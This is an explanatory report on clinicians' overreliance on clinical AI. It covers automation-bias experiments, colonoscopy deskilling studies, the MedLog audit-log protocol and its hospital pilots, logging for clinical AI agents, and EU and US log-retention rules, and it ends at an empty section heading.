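# Audit logs, peer review and review committees as checks on overreliance on clinical AI

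## Overreliance on clinical AI and the case for institutional checks

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning, including language models such as ChatGPT, to help diagnose and treat patients or document their care. It can mark suspicious areas on mammograms, draw boxes around polyps during a colonoscopy or propose diagnoses for a case a doctor types in. A clinician usually makes the final decision, so safety depends on that clinician catching the software's mistakes. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that this assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

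Some clinicians accept a wrong answer from the AI, some stop checking its answers, and some may lose skills they no longer practise. Hospitals can use three main institutional checks. An audit log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what the AI and its users did. In peer review, a colleague in the same field examines a clinician's case. A review committee is a standing hospital body that examines AI-assisted decisions in aggregate or after incidents, and can withdraw a tool or change how clinicians use it.

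Few trials have directly tested audit logs, peer review or review committees as checks on overreliance on clinical AI. There is better evidence that the overreliance exists, from studies of clinicians working with real AI or with suggestions they believed came from AI.

### Terms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. A radiologist who moves on from a scan sooner than usual because the AI marked nothing shows this bias, even if there was nothing to miss. Researchers first described it in aviation, and they distinguish two kinds of error that it causes.

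A commission error is following wrong automated advice despite better evidence against it. In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had falsely marked a harmless variation in a vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in seven of 30 with the false marks in view. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times, though the numbers are small.

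An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because an automated system did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included a large number of AI errors in the test set, so the size of the fall does not apply to ordinary screening.

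Overreliance on clinical AI covers both accepting output that is wrong and failing to check output when a check was due. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted discharge letter without reading it overrelies on the tool even if the letter turns out to be correct. Causes of overreliance include automation bias and lack of time.

Underreliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring correct AI output. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provides a possible example from a trial with 50 physicians and GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Physicians with access to GPT-4 reached a median score of 76% on written cases, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One explanation the paper offers is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the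 trial did not test this. A check that simply makes clinicians more suspicious of AI could reduce overreliance but increase underreliance by as much.

Loss of skill is a decline in what a clinician can do without the AI after a period of working with it. For example, an endoscopist might find fewer polyps with the detection software off than they did before they started using it. The term "overdependence" is best kept for a lasting habit of relying on the tool and the loss of skill that may come with it, since a single lapse at the bedside is different and easier to correct.

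### Not looking, and looking but deferring anyway

Two clinicians can make the same commission error for different reasons. Suppose an AI tool suggests pneumonia for a breathless patient whose blood test, one click away, points to heart failure. One doctor never opens the blood test. Another reads it, sees that it does not fit, and still writes "pneumonia" because the software is usually right. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first doctor's behavior weak automation bias and the second's strong automation bias. They link the weak form to complacency and negligence, and the strong form to more trust in the system than its reliability warrants.

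The final diagnosis in the patient's record is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only that record cannot tell them apart. A log of which results each doctor opened would reveal the doctor who never looked at the blood test, but it would show nothing wrong with the doctor who read it and kept the same diagnosis. To catch that second error, someone has to know what the doctor thought before the AI answered, or ask why the blood test did not change the diagnosis. A system can capture the earlier opinion by asking for an initial judgement, the clinician's own answer, before it shows the AI output. A colleague who reviews the case can ask about the blood test. The two errors also need different remedies, because a prompt to open the blood test does not help a doctor who has already read it.

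Asking clinicians for an initial judgement may also change the decision itself. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises research in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more than those who formed a view first.

In image reading the distinction is harder to observe. The evidence against a false mark is in the same image as the mark, so every reader has opened it, whether or not they looked at it. Finding out where readers looked in the breast-screening study required eye tracking, which few hospitals will do routinely.

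Jovchevski and colleagues also narrow the concept of automation bias by excluding errors made when no contrary evidence was available and errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. A reviewer who finds that a wrong AI answer became the final diagnosis therefore still has to establish whether the clinician had access to contrary evidence and enough time to find it. If the clinician lacked either, the fault lies with the tool or the staffing.

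### Two experiments with wrong advice

The best-known measurement of commission errors is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image. They believed a new AI product had produced it, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

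| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but the most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Sánchez gives reasons not to read these figures as rates for real screening: the AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion once in a hundred cases may behave differently, though it is not obvious in which direction. They would have less reason to distrust the tool, and so perhaps less reason to check its suggestions.

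Qazi and colleagues studied a similar question about language models in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases.

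Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration in the AEA RCT Registry, sets out a marking scheme that rewards sound reasoning as well as a correct final answer. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings they listed for and against each one, their final choice, and the next steps they proposed.

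Qazi and colleagues report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* that physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Reading a wrong recommendation probably did more harm than these averages suggest, because three of the six cases contained no planted error and consulting ChatGPT was optional. About 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

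The trial had no group working without AI and no untrained group, both of which a hospital would want for comparison. The 14-point difference is therefore between physicians given good advice and physicians given partly bad advice, and how they would have scored without AI is unknown. Sánchez notes that training did not prevent the effect in these physicians, but that the result does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

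### Is it the machine, or is it the wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the trial with a more basic objection. They think the effect comes from wrong information, whatever its source. If so, a mistaken referral letter or a confident senior colleague could have done the same damage, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

The trial's registration treats a larger gap between the two groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But both groups received advice from the same source, and only its correctness differed, so the gap measures how much the wrong advice lowered scores. Attributing any of that drop to automation would require a comparison with the same wrong advice from a source other than a machine.

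An experiment could separate the explanations by giving two groups of physicians the same wrong recommendations, labelled as an AI's in one group and a human specialist's in the other, and giving a third group no advice. It would record each physician's initial judgement, to count how many abandoned a right answer, and log which test results and reference works each physician opened afterwards. If automation has an effect of its own, physicians in the AI group should abandon right answers more often than those in the specialist group, or search less before settling on an answer. If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, the two advised groups should have similar results on both measures.

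Part of this experiment has been done. Sánchez cites a study in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This supports the objection on the size of the harm but does not establish whether the harm arises in the same way. Physicians might stop searching when the answer comes from an AI system, but keep searching and still defer to authority when it comes from a specialist.

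This dispute affects which checks a hospital should choose. If clinicians trust advice more because it comes from a machine, the hospital should address their trust in the tool. If fluent wrong advice misleads them equally whatever its source, warnings about AI in particular will achieve little, and the hospital would do better to make clinicians verify all advice and to reduce the number of wrong answers that reach them. Either way, there is still a case for some check, because a language model may offer advice on every patient and can repeat one mistake to every doctor who asks the same question.

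### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Studies of skill loss must instead measure how clinicians perform when the AI is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers.

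The centres introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. After that, the software turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same endoscopists worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction (795 procedures) and the three months after it (648 procedures). Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

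In the later period, the detection rate was 25.3% for procedures with AI and 22.4% for those without. A hospital that compared only these two rates would have concluded that the software was helping. It would have needed the earlier rate of 28.4% to suspect that something had gone wrong.

However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity at the centres. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier endoscopists may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the study lacks data on withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel on the way out. Differences in withdrawal time could affect detection considerably. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where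 they had been highest, as one would expect if the earlier figures had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Later, larger studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced endoscopists, the shares were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the difference between the periods before and after AI disappeared after adjustment. In Japan, Okumura and colleagues tracked 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 procedures. According to the *Author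 commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), endoscopists with high detection rates continued to improve in procedures without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but identifies the use of a single centre and the presence of the software's developers on the research team as weaknesses.

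The Norwegian result contradicts the Polish one less than it first appears to. Pedersen and colleagues tested endoscopists after the AI had been withdrawn, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on alternate days. Clinicians might become less vigilant while the software is still part of their routine and recover once it is gone. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from the AI while using it, so they may never have relied on it. A lasting loss of skill is unproven on present evidence, but a temporary drop in vigilance among clinicians who work partly with AI is plausible and deserves monitoring. The Polish investigators described their study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) and other correspondence.

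Van de Sande and colleagues argue that such a drop is not always damage, because when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can turn their attention elsewhere, for instance to exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only where institutions fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is absent or misleading. They advise auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators.

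### From a record to a patient

Individual clinicians are badly placed to notice any of this. The 19 Polish endoscopists performed on average about 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the later period, so a fall of six percentage points amounts to two patients each, too few to notice from memory. Failures of the tool itself can be just as hard for clinicians to notice, because they see its alerts one patient at a time. Sánchez describes a commercial sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

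This is the main argument for institutional checks, since an institution can count cases across patients and clinicians. It supports the need for these checks but does not show that they work. An audit log, peer reviewer or committee can help only if five things happen in order.

1. A decision enters the record. The record has to hold the AI's output as the clinician saw it, together with the clinician's final decision, and preferably the initial judgement as well. It also has to include cases in which the AI flagged nothing, because omission errors occur there, and cases done without AI, because loss of skill shows up nowhere else. A sample is enough, provided that it is not a sample of the easy cases.

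2. Somebody detects overreliance in the record. That requires an independent way of knowing when the AI was wrong, such as a pathology result or later follow-up. Agreement between clinician and AI proves nothing by itself, since agreeing with a correct answer is good practice. There must also be enough cases to tell a pattern from chance, which for a single clinician there often will not be.

3. Somebody who can act learns of it. A clinician can change a habit, and a committee can change a setting or withdraw the tool. The information has to arrive soon enough to be useful, and the recipient has to believe it. If clinicians expect it to serve as evidence against them, they may start to manage the record instead of their practice.

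4. Behaviour changes, or the tool does. The clinician needs to check more in the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong, and to go on accepting its advice where it is right. General suspicion would only replace overreliance with underreliance. A hospital can also alter the tool, for example by showing the AI's answer later or by adding a warning cue, an approach that researchers have since tried in a randomised trial.

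5. Patients benefit. Fewer of them have to suffer a missed cancer or a wrong treatment, and that gain has to exceed what the check costs in clinicians' time and in good advice that they now turn down. Better scores on written cases do not establish this. Neither, quite, does a higher adenoma detection rate, although its known link to cancer prevention makes it a better stand-in than most.

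## What an audit log of clinical AI records

Hospitals already keep audit logs, though not of AI. Whenever a clinician opens a patient's chart, the electronic health record (the software that holds notes, test results and prescriptions) logs the user, the file and the time. According to the US health department's *January 2017 cyber newsletter* (HHS, 2017), audit logs usually record what users do in an application, including the data files they open and close. Hospitals keep these logs largely for security, but researchers also use them to study clinical work. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) cites one study of what physicians did after opening an alert, and another that linked trauma teams' use of the record to patients' length of stay.

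These logs do not capture the use of AI models. If a chart displays an AI risk score, the audit log can show that a doctor opened the chart at 14:07, but not that the score was 81% at that moment, which version of the model produced it, or which test results the model received. The score may have changed by 14:12, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the next month. If the doctor consulted a chatbot in another program, the health record's log does not show it.

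### The nine fields of MedLog

Noori and colleagues propose a protocol called MedLog to fill this gap. They modelled it on syslog, the standard format in which computers and network devices report events to a central server. MedLog creates one record each time a person or program requests an output from an AI model. Examples include a doctor's question to a chatbot, a risk calculation that runs overnight, and a request from one AI system to another. Each record has nine fields.

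| Field | Contents | Bearing on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time of the call, server, event identifier | Puts the AI output in order with the clinician's actions |
| Model instance | Model and version | Separates a fault in one version from a habit among its users |
| User identity | The program that called the model and, where possible, the person behind it | Allows a count by clinician or by ward |
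| Target identity | Usually the patient | Connects the output to the chart |
| Inputs | The data or prompt, or a pointer to them | Shows whether the model had the contrary evidence |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Reasoning traces, retrieved documents, confidence estimates | Helps explain why the model was wrong |
| Outputs | The score, text or recommendation meant for the clinician or patient | Preserves the advice itself |
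| Outcomes | Clinical actions and patient results, where available | Shows the final decision and whether the AI was right |
| User feedback | Ratings and comments | May show why a clinician agreed or disagreed |

The outcomes field matters most here. It can hold entries from the health record's own audit log, such as which screens a clinician opened after viewing the AI output, connecting the two kinds of log. It is also the hardest field to fill, because a diagnosis may be confirmed months later at another hospital, and a clinician may do what the AI recommended for unrelated reasons. Noori and colleagues suggest grading each link between an output and an outcome by the strength of the evidence for it.

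The log may not identify the person who used the AI, because the protocol requires only the identifier of the program that made the call and asks for the human user's identity where possible. In an outpatient clinic, one doctor usually sees both the patient and the AI output. On a hospital ward, a team may act on the same score, so the hospital may be able to count overreliance by ward but not by clinician.

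The inputs field helps find faults that no user could see. Noori and colleagues describe a model that Clalit Health Services in Israel used to predict hospital admissions. In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new kit for one blood test, and the model's input values gradually drifted. Clalit detected the shift in mid-2023 by monitoring the inputs. In a simulation of the following 18 months, the drift changed the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients, but the same change in a more influential test could have had a large effect.

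### How a record grows, and what a hospital keeps

The software starts a MedLog record when it calls the model, sending a first message with the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages carry the same event identifier and add information as it becomes available, such as the output after a few seconds, a doctor's comment that afternoon or a biopsy result three weeks later. A failed call still leaves a record. Noori and colleagues advise sending the messages in the background so that alerts don't have to wait for the logging.

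AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps, complicate logging. One request from a doctor may lead an agent to search the chart, ask a second model to summarise an old scan and draft a referral from the summary. MedLog gives each model call its own record. A run identifier groups all the records from one task, and a parent identifier shows which call led to which. If the referral contains a mistake, a reviewer can trace it back to the summary or the scan. Noori and colleagues concede that it is sometimes unclear what counts as a single call when an agent splits up its task, consults tools and updates its memory. They leave a full demonstration with agents to future work.

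MedLog would produce an estimated gigabytes to terabytes of data a day for each hospital, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for syslog. To save space, a hospital can store pointers to images instead of copies. It can also record full details during a pilot or after a software update, and later keep them only for a sample of cases or for cases that exceed a risk threshold. It can keep summaries for years after deleting the detailed traces.

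The risk threshold is a poor way to choose which cases to store in detail if the aim is to catch overreliance. It favours cases that somebody or something has already recognised as unusual, and Noori and colleagues warn that the neglected low-risk cases might have revealed long-term automation bias. A hospital that needs to save space would do better to keep the basic fields for every call and also store a random sample of uneventful cases in detail.

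### One case through the log

This invented case adds a timeline to the earlier example of pneumonia and heart failure. A 74-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department short of breath. The department uses an AI tool to suggest diagnoses, but asks doctors for an initial judgement before showing them the tool's suggestion. A blood test result pointing to heart failure has been in her chart since 13:40.

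| Time | Event | Where the entry would sit |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The doctor opens the triage note and the chest X-ray | Health record's audit log |
| 14:06 | The doctor enters "heart failure" as the initial judgement | No standard place |
| 14:07 | The AI tool displays "pneumonia, 81%" | MedLog: outputs, with the model version and inputs |
| 14:08 | The doctor opens the AI's explanation but not the blood test | Health record's audit log; MedLog can copy it under outcomes |
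| 14:11 | The doctor records pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics | Health record; MedLog: outcomes |
| Next day | An ultrasound scan of the heart confirms heart failure, and the team finds no infection | Health record; MedLog: outcomes, in a later message |

The log contains enough to establish that this is a commission error. The doctor had the right answer at 14:06 and gave it up four minutes after the wrong advice appeared, without opening the result that contradicted that advice.

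A reviewer could misread this case if the log were missing any one of four entries. Without the AI output, the case would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis. Without the ultrasound result, it would look as if the doctor had sensibly accepted a correct suggestion. Without the list of opened screens, the reviewer could not tell whether the doctor had failed to look or had looked and still deferred to the AI. Without the doctor's initial judgement, the reviewer could not rule out that the doctor had suspected pneumonia from the start. The AI might then have only confirmed an error the doctor was already about to make, which is still a problem but has a different cause.

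Of these entries, hospitals are least likely to have the clinician's initial judgement. An ordinary audit log records actions, not opinions. MedLog goes much further than any standard in wide use, but it has no field for the initial judgement either, so a hospital that adopted the protocol in full could still be unable to count how often its doctors abandon right answers for wrong ones. The user feedback field does not solve this, because clinicians comment on an output only after seeing it.

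A hospital could add the doctor's initial judgement as a separate event under the same run identifier. The time stamp would have to show that the doctor entered it before the output appeared, and the software would have to prevent later changes. This takes the doctor a few seconds in every case. It suits a diagnostic assistant, which answers a question at a definite moment, better than a monitor that updates a patient's risk every few minutes, because with the monitor there is no natural point before the clinician has seen its output. For such monitors, a hospital may have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a working diagnosis in the notes or a test that the doctor ordered before the alarm.

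### What the pilots found

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog at four sites. The pilots mainly tested whether logs reveal faults in AI tools, and none measured overreliance. Two involved clinicians responding to AI alerts, and the others logged a hospital reporting system and a tool for appointment staff.

The most informative pilot took place in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, Switzerland. A model called BEACON recalculates every patient's risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes and raises an alarm when the risk is high. Over 114 days, the log accumulated 223,840 records from 212 patients.

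Clinicians had reported a burst of alarms just after patients arrived, and the researchers used the log to count them. The first hour after admission accounted for 16.5% of all alarms. The rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later deteriorated as for those who remained stable, so these alarms gave little useful warning, and they came when doctors were already paying close attention. Because of these findings, the unit withheld alerts from physicians during the first hour. The pilot reports no figures on whether clinicians then paid more attention to the remaining alarms.

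The log also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. To predict circulatory failure, BEACON uses blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen. In the eight hours before circulatory failure, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Noori and colleagues conclude that the model partly treats recent testing as a sign that doctors are worried. The score can therefore fall because the data are old, which a clinician may mistake for improvement in the patient.

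This can easily lead to omission errors. A low score might discourage a doctor from ordering a new test, and the lack of a new test would lower the score further. BEACON's developers tested for this effect before deployment and found it to be minor, but their test excluded moments when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

The researchers then asked whether alarms changed what clinicians did. In the four hours after an alarm for circulatory failure, the probability of a lactate test was 74%, against 60% in comparison periods drawn at random from the same patients' stays. After adjustment for the time since the previous test, clinicians ordered the next one at 1.84 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). This pattern is consistent with doctors using the test to check the alarm, which would be good practice. It does not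 prove that the alarms caused the extra tests, because doctors may have independently noticed the same deterioration that triggered the alarms.

A better comparison may be possible. The pilot ran inside a randomised trial in which parts of the unit alternate between periods with and without BEACON alerts, and the MedLog records cover only patients whose doctors received the alerts. If the model also runs silently in the other periods, researchers could compare testing after alarms that doctors saw with testing after alarms that nobody saw. Even that comparison would show only how doctors respond to alarms. Overreliance by omission would appear when BEACON raises no alarm, as less testing than the same patients would have had without it.

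BEACON also predicted respiratory failure less accurately in older patients. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those aged 65 or over. Clinicians would need to know this to calibrate their trust in it, and they are unlikely to work it out from their own patients.

In Ho Chi Minh City, a model used signals from a wearable sensor to predict when tetanus was becoming severe. The pilot covered only 15 patients, but it came closest to recording clinicians' judgement, since 1,105 of its 3,406 records include a clinician's view of the alert at the time. For one patient, the researchers compared these views with what happened next. The clinician confirmed eight alerts as signs of severe disease. The clinician dismissed or was uncertain about another five, which came within six hours of the patient's progression to the most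 severe grade. Twenty more were false alarms. The five alerts look like underreliance, which no one could have identified from a log without the clinician's view. However, the example is very small, and the clinician who assessed the alerts was not involved in treating the patients.

At the University of California San Diego, a language model answered questions about patients' records for a report on the quality of sepsis care. The system asked the model each question seven times and logged every answer. On average, 95.4% of pairs of answers matched. Agreement was perfect on whether a patient was pregnant but only 86.4% on whether there had been an infection, which requires interpreting free-text notes. Staff could start by checking answers with low agreement, but answers with high agreement may also be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

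The New York pilot was by far the largest, with 2,914,264 records on 791,319 patients. Its model predicts which patients will miss an appointment, and its main users are schedulers. The model became less accurate during severe weather. It also predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, when they actually missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the predictions, so a small random sample of the log would probably have left them out. A hospital that keeps only a sample of its log to save space is less able to find rare failures like this.

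### Logs for AI agents

When an AI agent does a whole diagnostic work-up, the clinician who receives the result has more to check than a single score. Most agents built on language models leave a transcript of their reasoning and actions, but Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* that the explanations in such a transcript may omit the findings that led to a decision. A reviewer could read the whole transcript and still not learn why the agent chose one diagnosis over another.

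At each step, a model in the clinical AI system Decision2Care assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as the possible diagnoses or the next test. A separate program then applies fixed rules, such as ordering a test if its probability is at least 0.5. The system produces no free text. The log holds the question, the patient information available at that point, all the probabilities and the rule. Reviewers can run the same question through the model again, or delete one result and repeat the work-up to see whether the diagnosis changes.

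In one logged case, a patient had abdominal pain. From the history alone, Decision2Care gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the patient's gallbladder had recently been removed, and 0.05 to the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest. A reader of the log can find both the early mistake and the scan that corrected it. When Bao and colleagues deleted two enzyme results from the records of patients with pancreatitis and repeated the diagnoses, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. Deleting the imaging reports did not change accuracy.

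Keeping this kind of log seems to reduce accuracy slightly. On 546 past emergency admissions, Decision2Care was right in 86.5% of cases, while agents that reason in text were right in 86.1% to 91.7%, depending on the language model. But Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, compared with more than 90 seconds for the agents, which makes repeated runs practical. Each case involved an average of 233 questions, and few clinicians will read that many log entries. A reviewer would need to start from the steps where the leading diagnosis changed, or from cases in which the system was unsure. These results come from stored records, so it is not known whether clinicians catch more errors when they have such a log.

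*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that take actions, such as sending a referral to a nursing facility. The agent can only propose an action. A separate layer checks the proposal against the patient's data and the hospital's rules, then approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or passes it to a member of staff. A decision record lists the evidence, the rules that applied, the alternatives and the verdict. It also shows what information was available when the agent made its proposal, so that a later reviewer does not judge the decision by facts that emerged afterwards.

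ClinGuard's log makes secret changes hard. Each entry contains a cryptographic hash of the one before it, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the text it was computed from. Editing an old entry therefore breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. Wu and colleagues call the log tamper-evident rather than immutable, because an administrator with enough access could delete the latest entries, or replace both the log and the software that verifies it. They also require storage that nobody can overwrite, a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff, and regular publication of the latest hash to an outside party.

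The same protection would suit doctors' initial judgements, because a doctor who quietly changed "heart failure" to "pneumonia" after seeing the AI's answer would erase the only evidence of the switch.

The log needs little computing time. In bench tests, adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds even with 100,000 entries already in the log, and checking the whole chain took about two thirds of a second. Wu and colleagues also planted faults in proposals, such as an invented policy number or a missing prerequisite, and ClinGuard caught 91.1% of them in synthetic records and 87.4% in records from real patients. The planted faults came from ClinGuard's own rules, so errors that arise in practice may be harder to catch. ClinGuard has not run in live care, but a trial at Duke University's hospitals is being planned.

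### What the law requires

European law will require logs for much clinical AI, but the requirement does not apply yet. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and allow the organisations that use the system to monitor it (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The International Bar Association's *AI-based medical devices* explains that AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if it needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. A general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use may therefore fall outside these duties, even if doctors consult it every day.

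The Act is vague about what a clinical AI log must contain. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended and who verified the result. A manufacturer of clinical AI could plausibly comply with a log that records the software's operation but nothing about what the doctor thought or did.

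Article 19 covers log-keeping by providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and Article 26 covers log-keeping by deployers, which include hospitals. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

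Six months is a short time to keep logs, given how late some of the most important errors are discovered. A cancer missed on a scan read with an AI tool may not be found until a year or more later. If the hospital has deleted the log by then, nobody can check whether the AI had marked the area. The Act requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, which arguably means keeping cancer screening logs for longer, but it does not specify how long.

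The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all three articles. They now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* confirms that this includes medical devices. They apply to stand-alone systems on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many hospitals could therefore keep using older tools without the required logs for years.

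In the United States, HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy and security of health information, requires healthcare organisations to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient information. This audit-control rule does not mention AI, but it covers AI tools that handle such information. *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*, a summary by the vendor D3Rx, notes that the rule does not specify which events to log or what to retain. A hospital can therefore satisfy it with an ordinary log of who opened which file.

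HIPAA's six-year retention rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), covers the written records of any action, activity or assessment that the security rules require an organisation to document. It does not name audit logs, although people sometimes read it as requiring logs to be kept for six years. A hospital's written report on a review of its logs could well fall under the rule even where the raw entries do not. Other laws, the hospital's own policy or a lawsuit may require it to keep the raw log for longer.

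### What a log cannot show

A log records what happened on a computer, but much of the checking that matters happens away from it. In the invented case, the entry at 14:02 shows that the doctor opened the chest X-ray, but not whether the doctor studied it for signs of fluid or glanced at it while talking to a nurse. The time until the next click is a weak clue, because a long gap may mean careful reading or a phone call. Similarly, the AI output may have been on the screen without the doctor reading it.

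An unopened file can also mislead reviewers. The doctor who never opened the blood test may have heard the result from a colleague or seen it on someone else's screen. A reviewer who treated the missing click as proof of negligence would sometimes accuse a doctor who had checked. Reviewers would do better to use the log to choose which cases to ask about than to decide those cases.

Noori and colleagues note that MedLog would not record a clinician's use of a consumer chatbot on a personal phone. If clinicians feel monitored when they use the hospital's own tool, some may switch to a chatbot on their phone. The hospital's figures would then improve because the riskiest use was no longer logged.

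The initial judgement in a log may also not be a considered one. A doctor in a hurry may enter the first plausible diagnosis just to see the AI's answer. Changing it later would then look like overreliance, even though the doctor had only begun to think about the case when entering it. Noori and colleagues raise the general problem that people may work to improve a logged measure rather than the care it is meant to reflect. For example, if a hospital began to count unopened test results, clinicians could open every result and immediately close it.

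## Measuring overreliance from the record

The easiest figure to compute from a hospital's logs of AI outputs and final decisions is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the two match. Computing it does not require knowing the clinician's initial judgement or who was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and eight of them reported the agreement rate.

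A high agreement rate may mean that clinicians approve whatever the software suggests, that the software is good, or that the cases are easy and the clinicians would have given the same answers without it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the same agreement rate can accompany very different levels of accuracy. If an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, their accuracy could be 100% if they overrode all its errors and nothing else, or 33.3% if they overrode only correct answers.

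### Two clinicians with the same agreement rate

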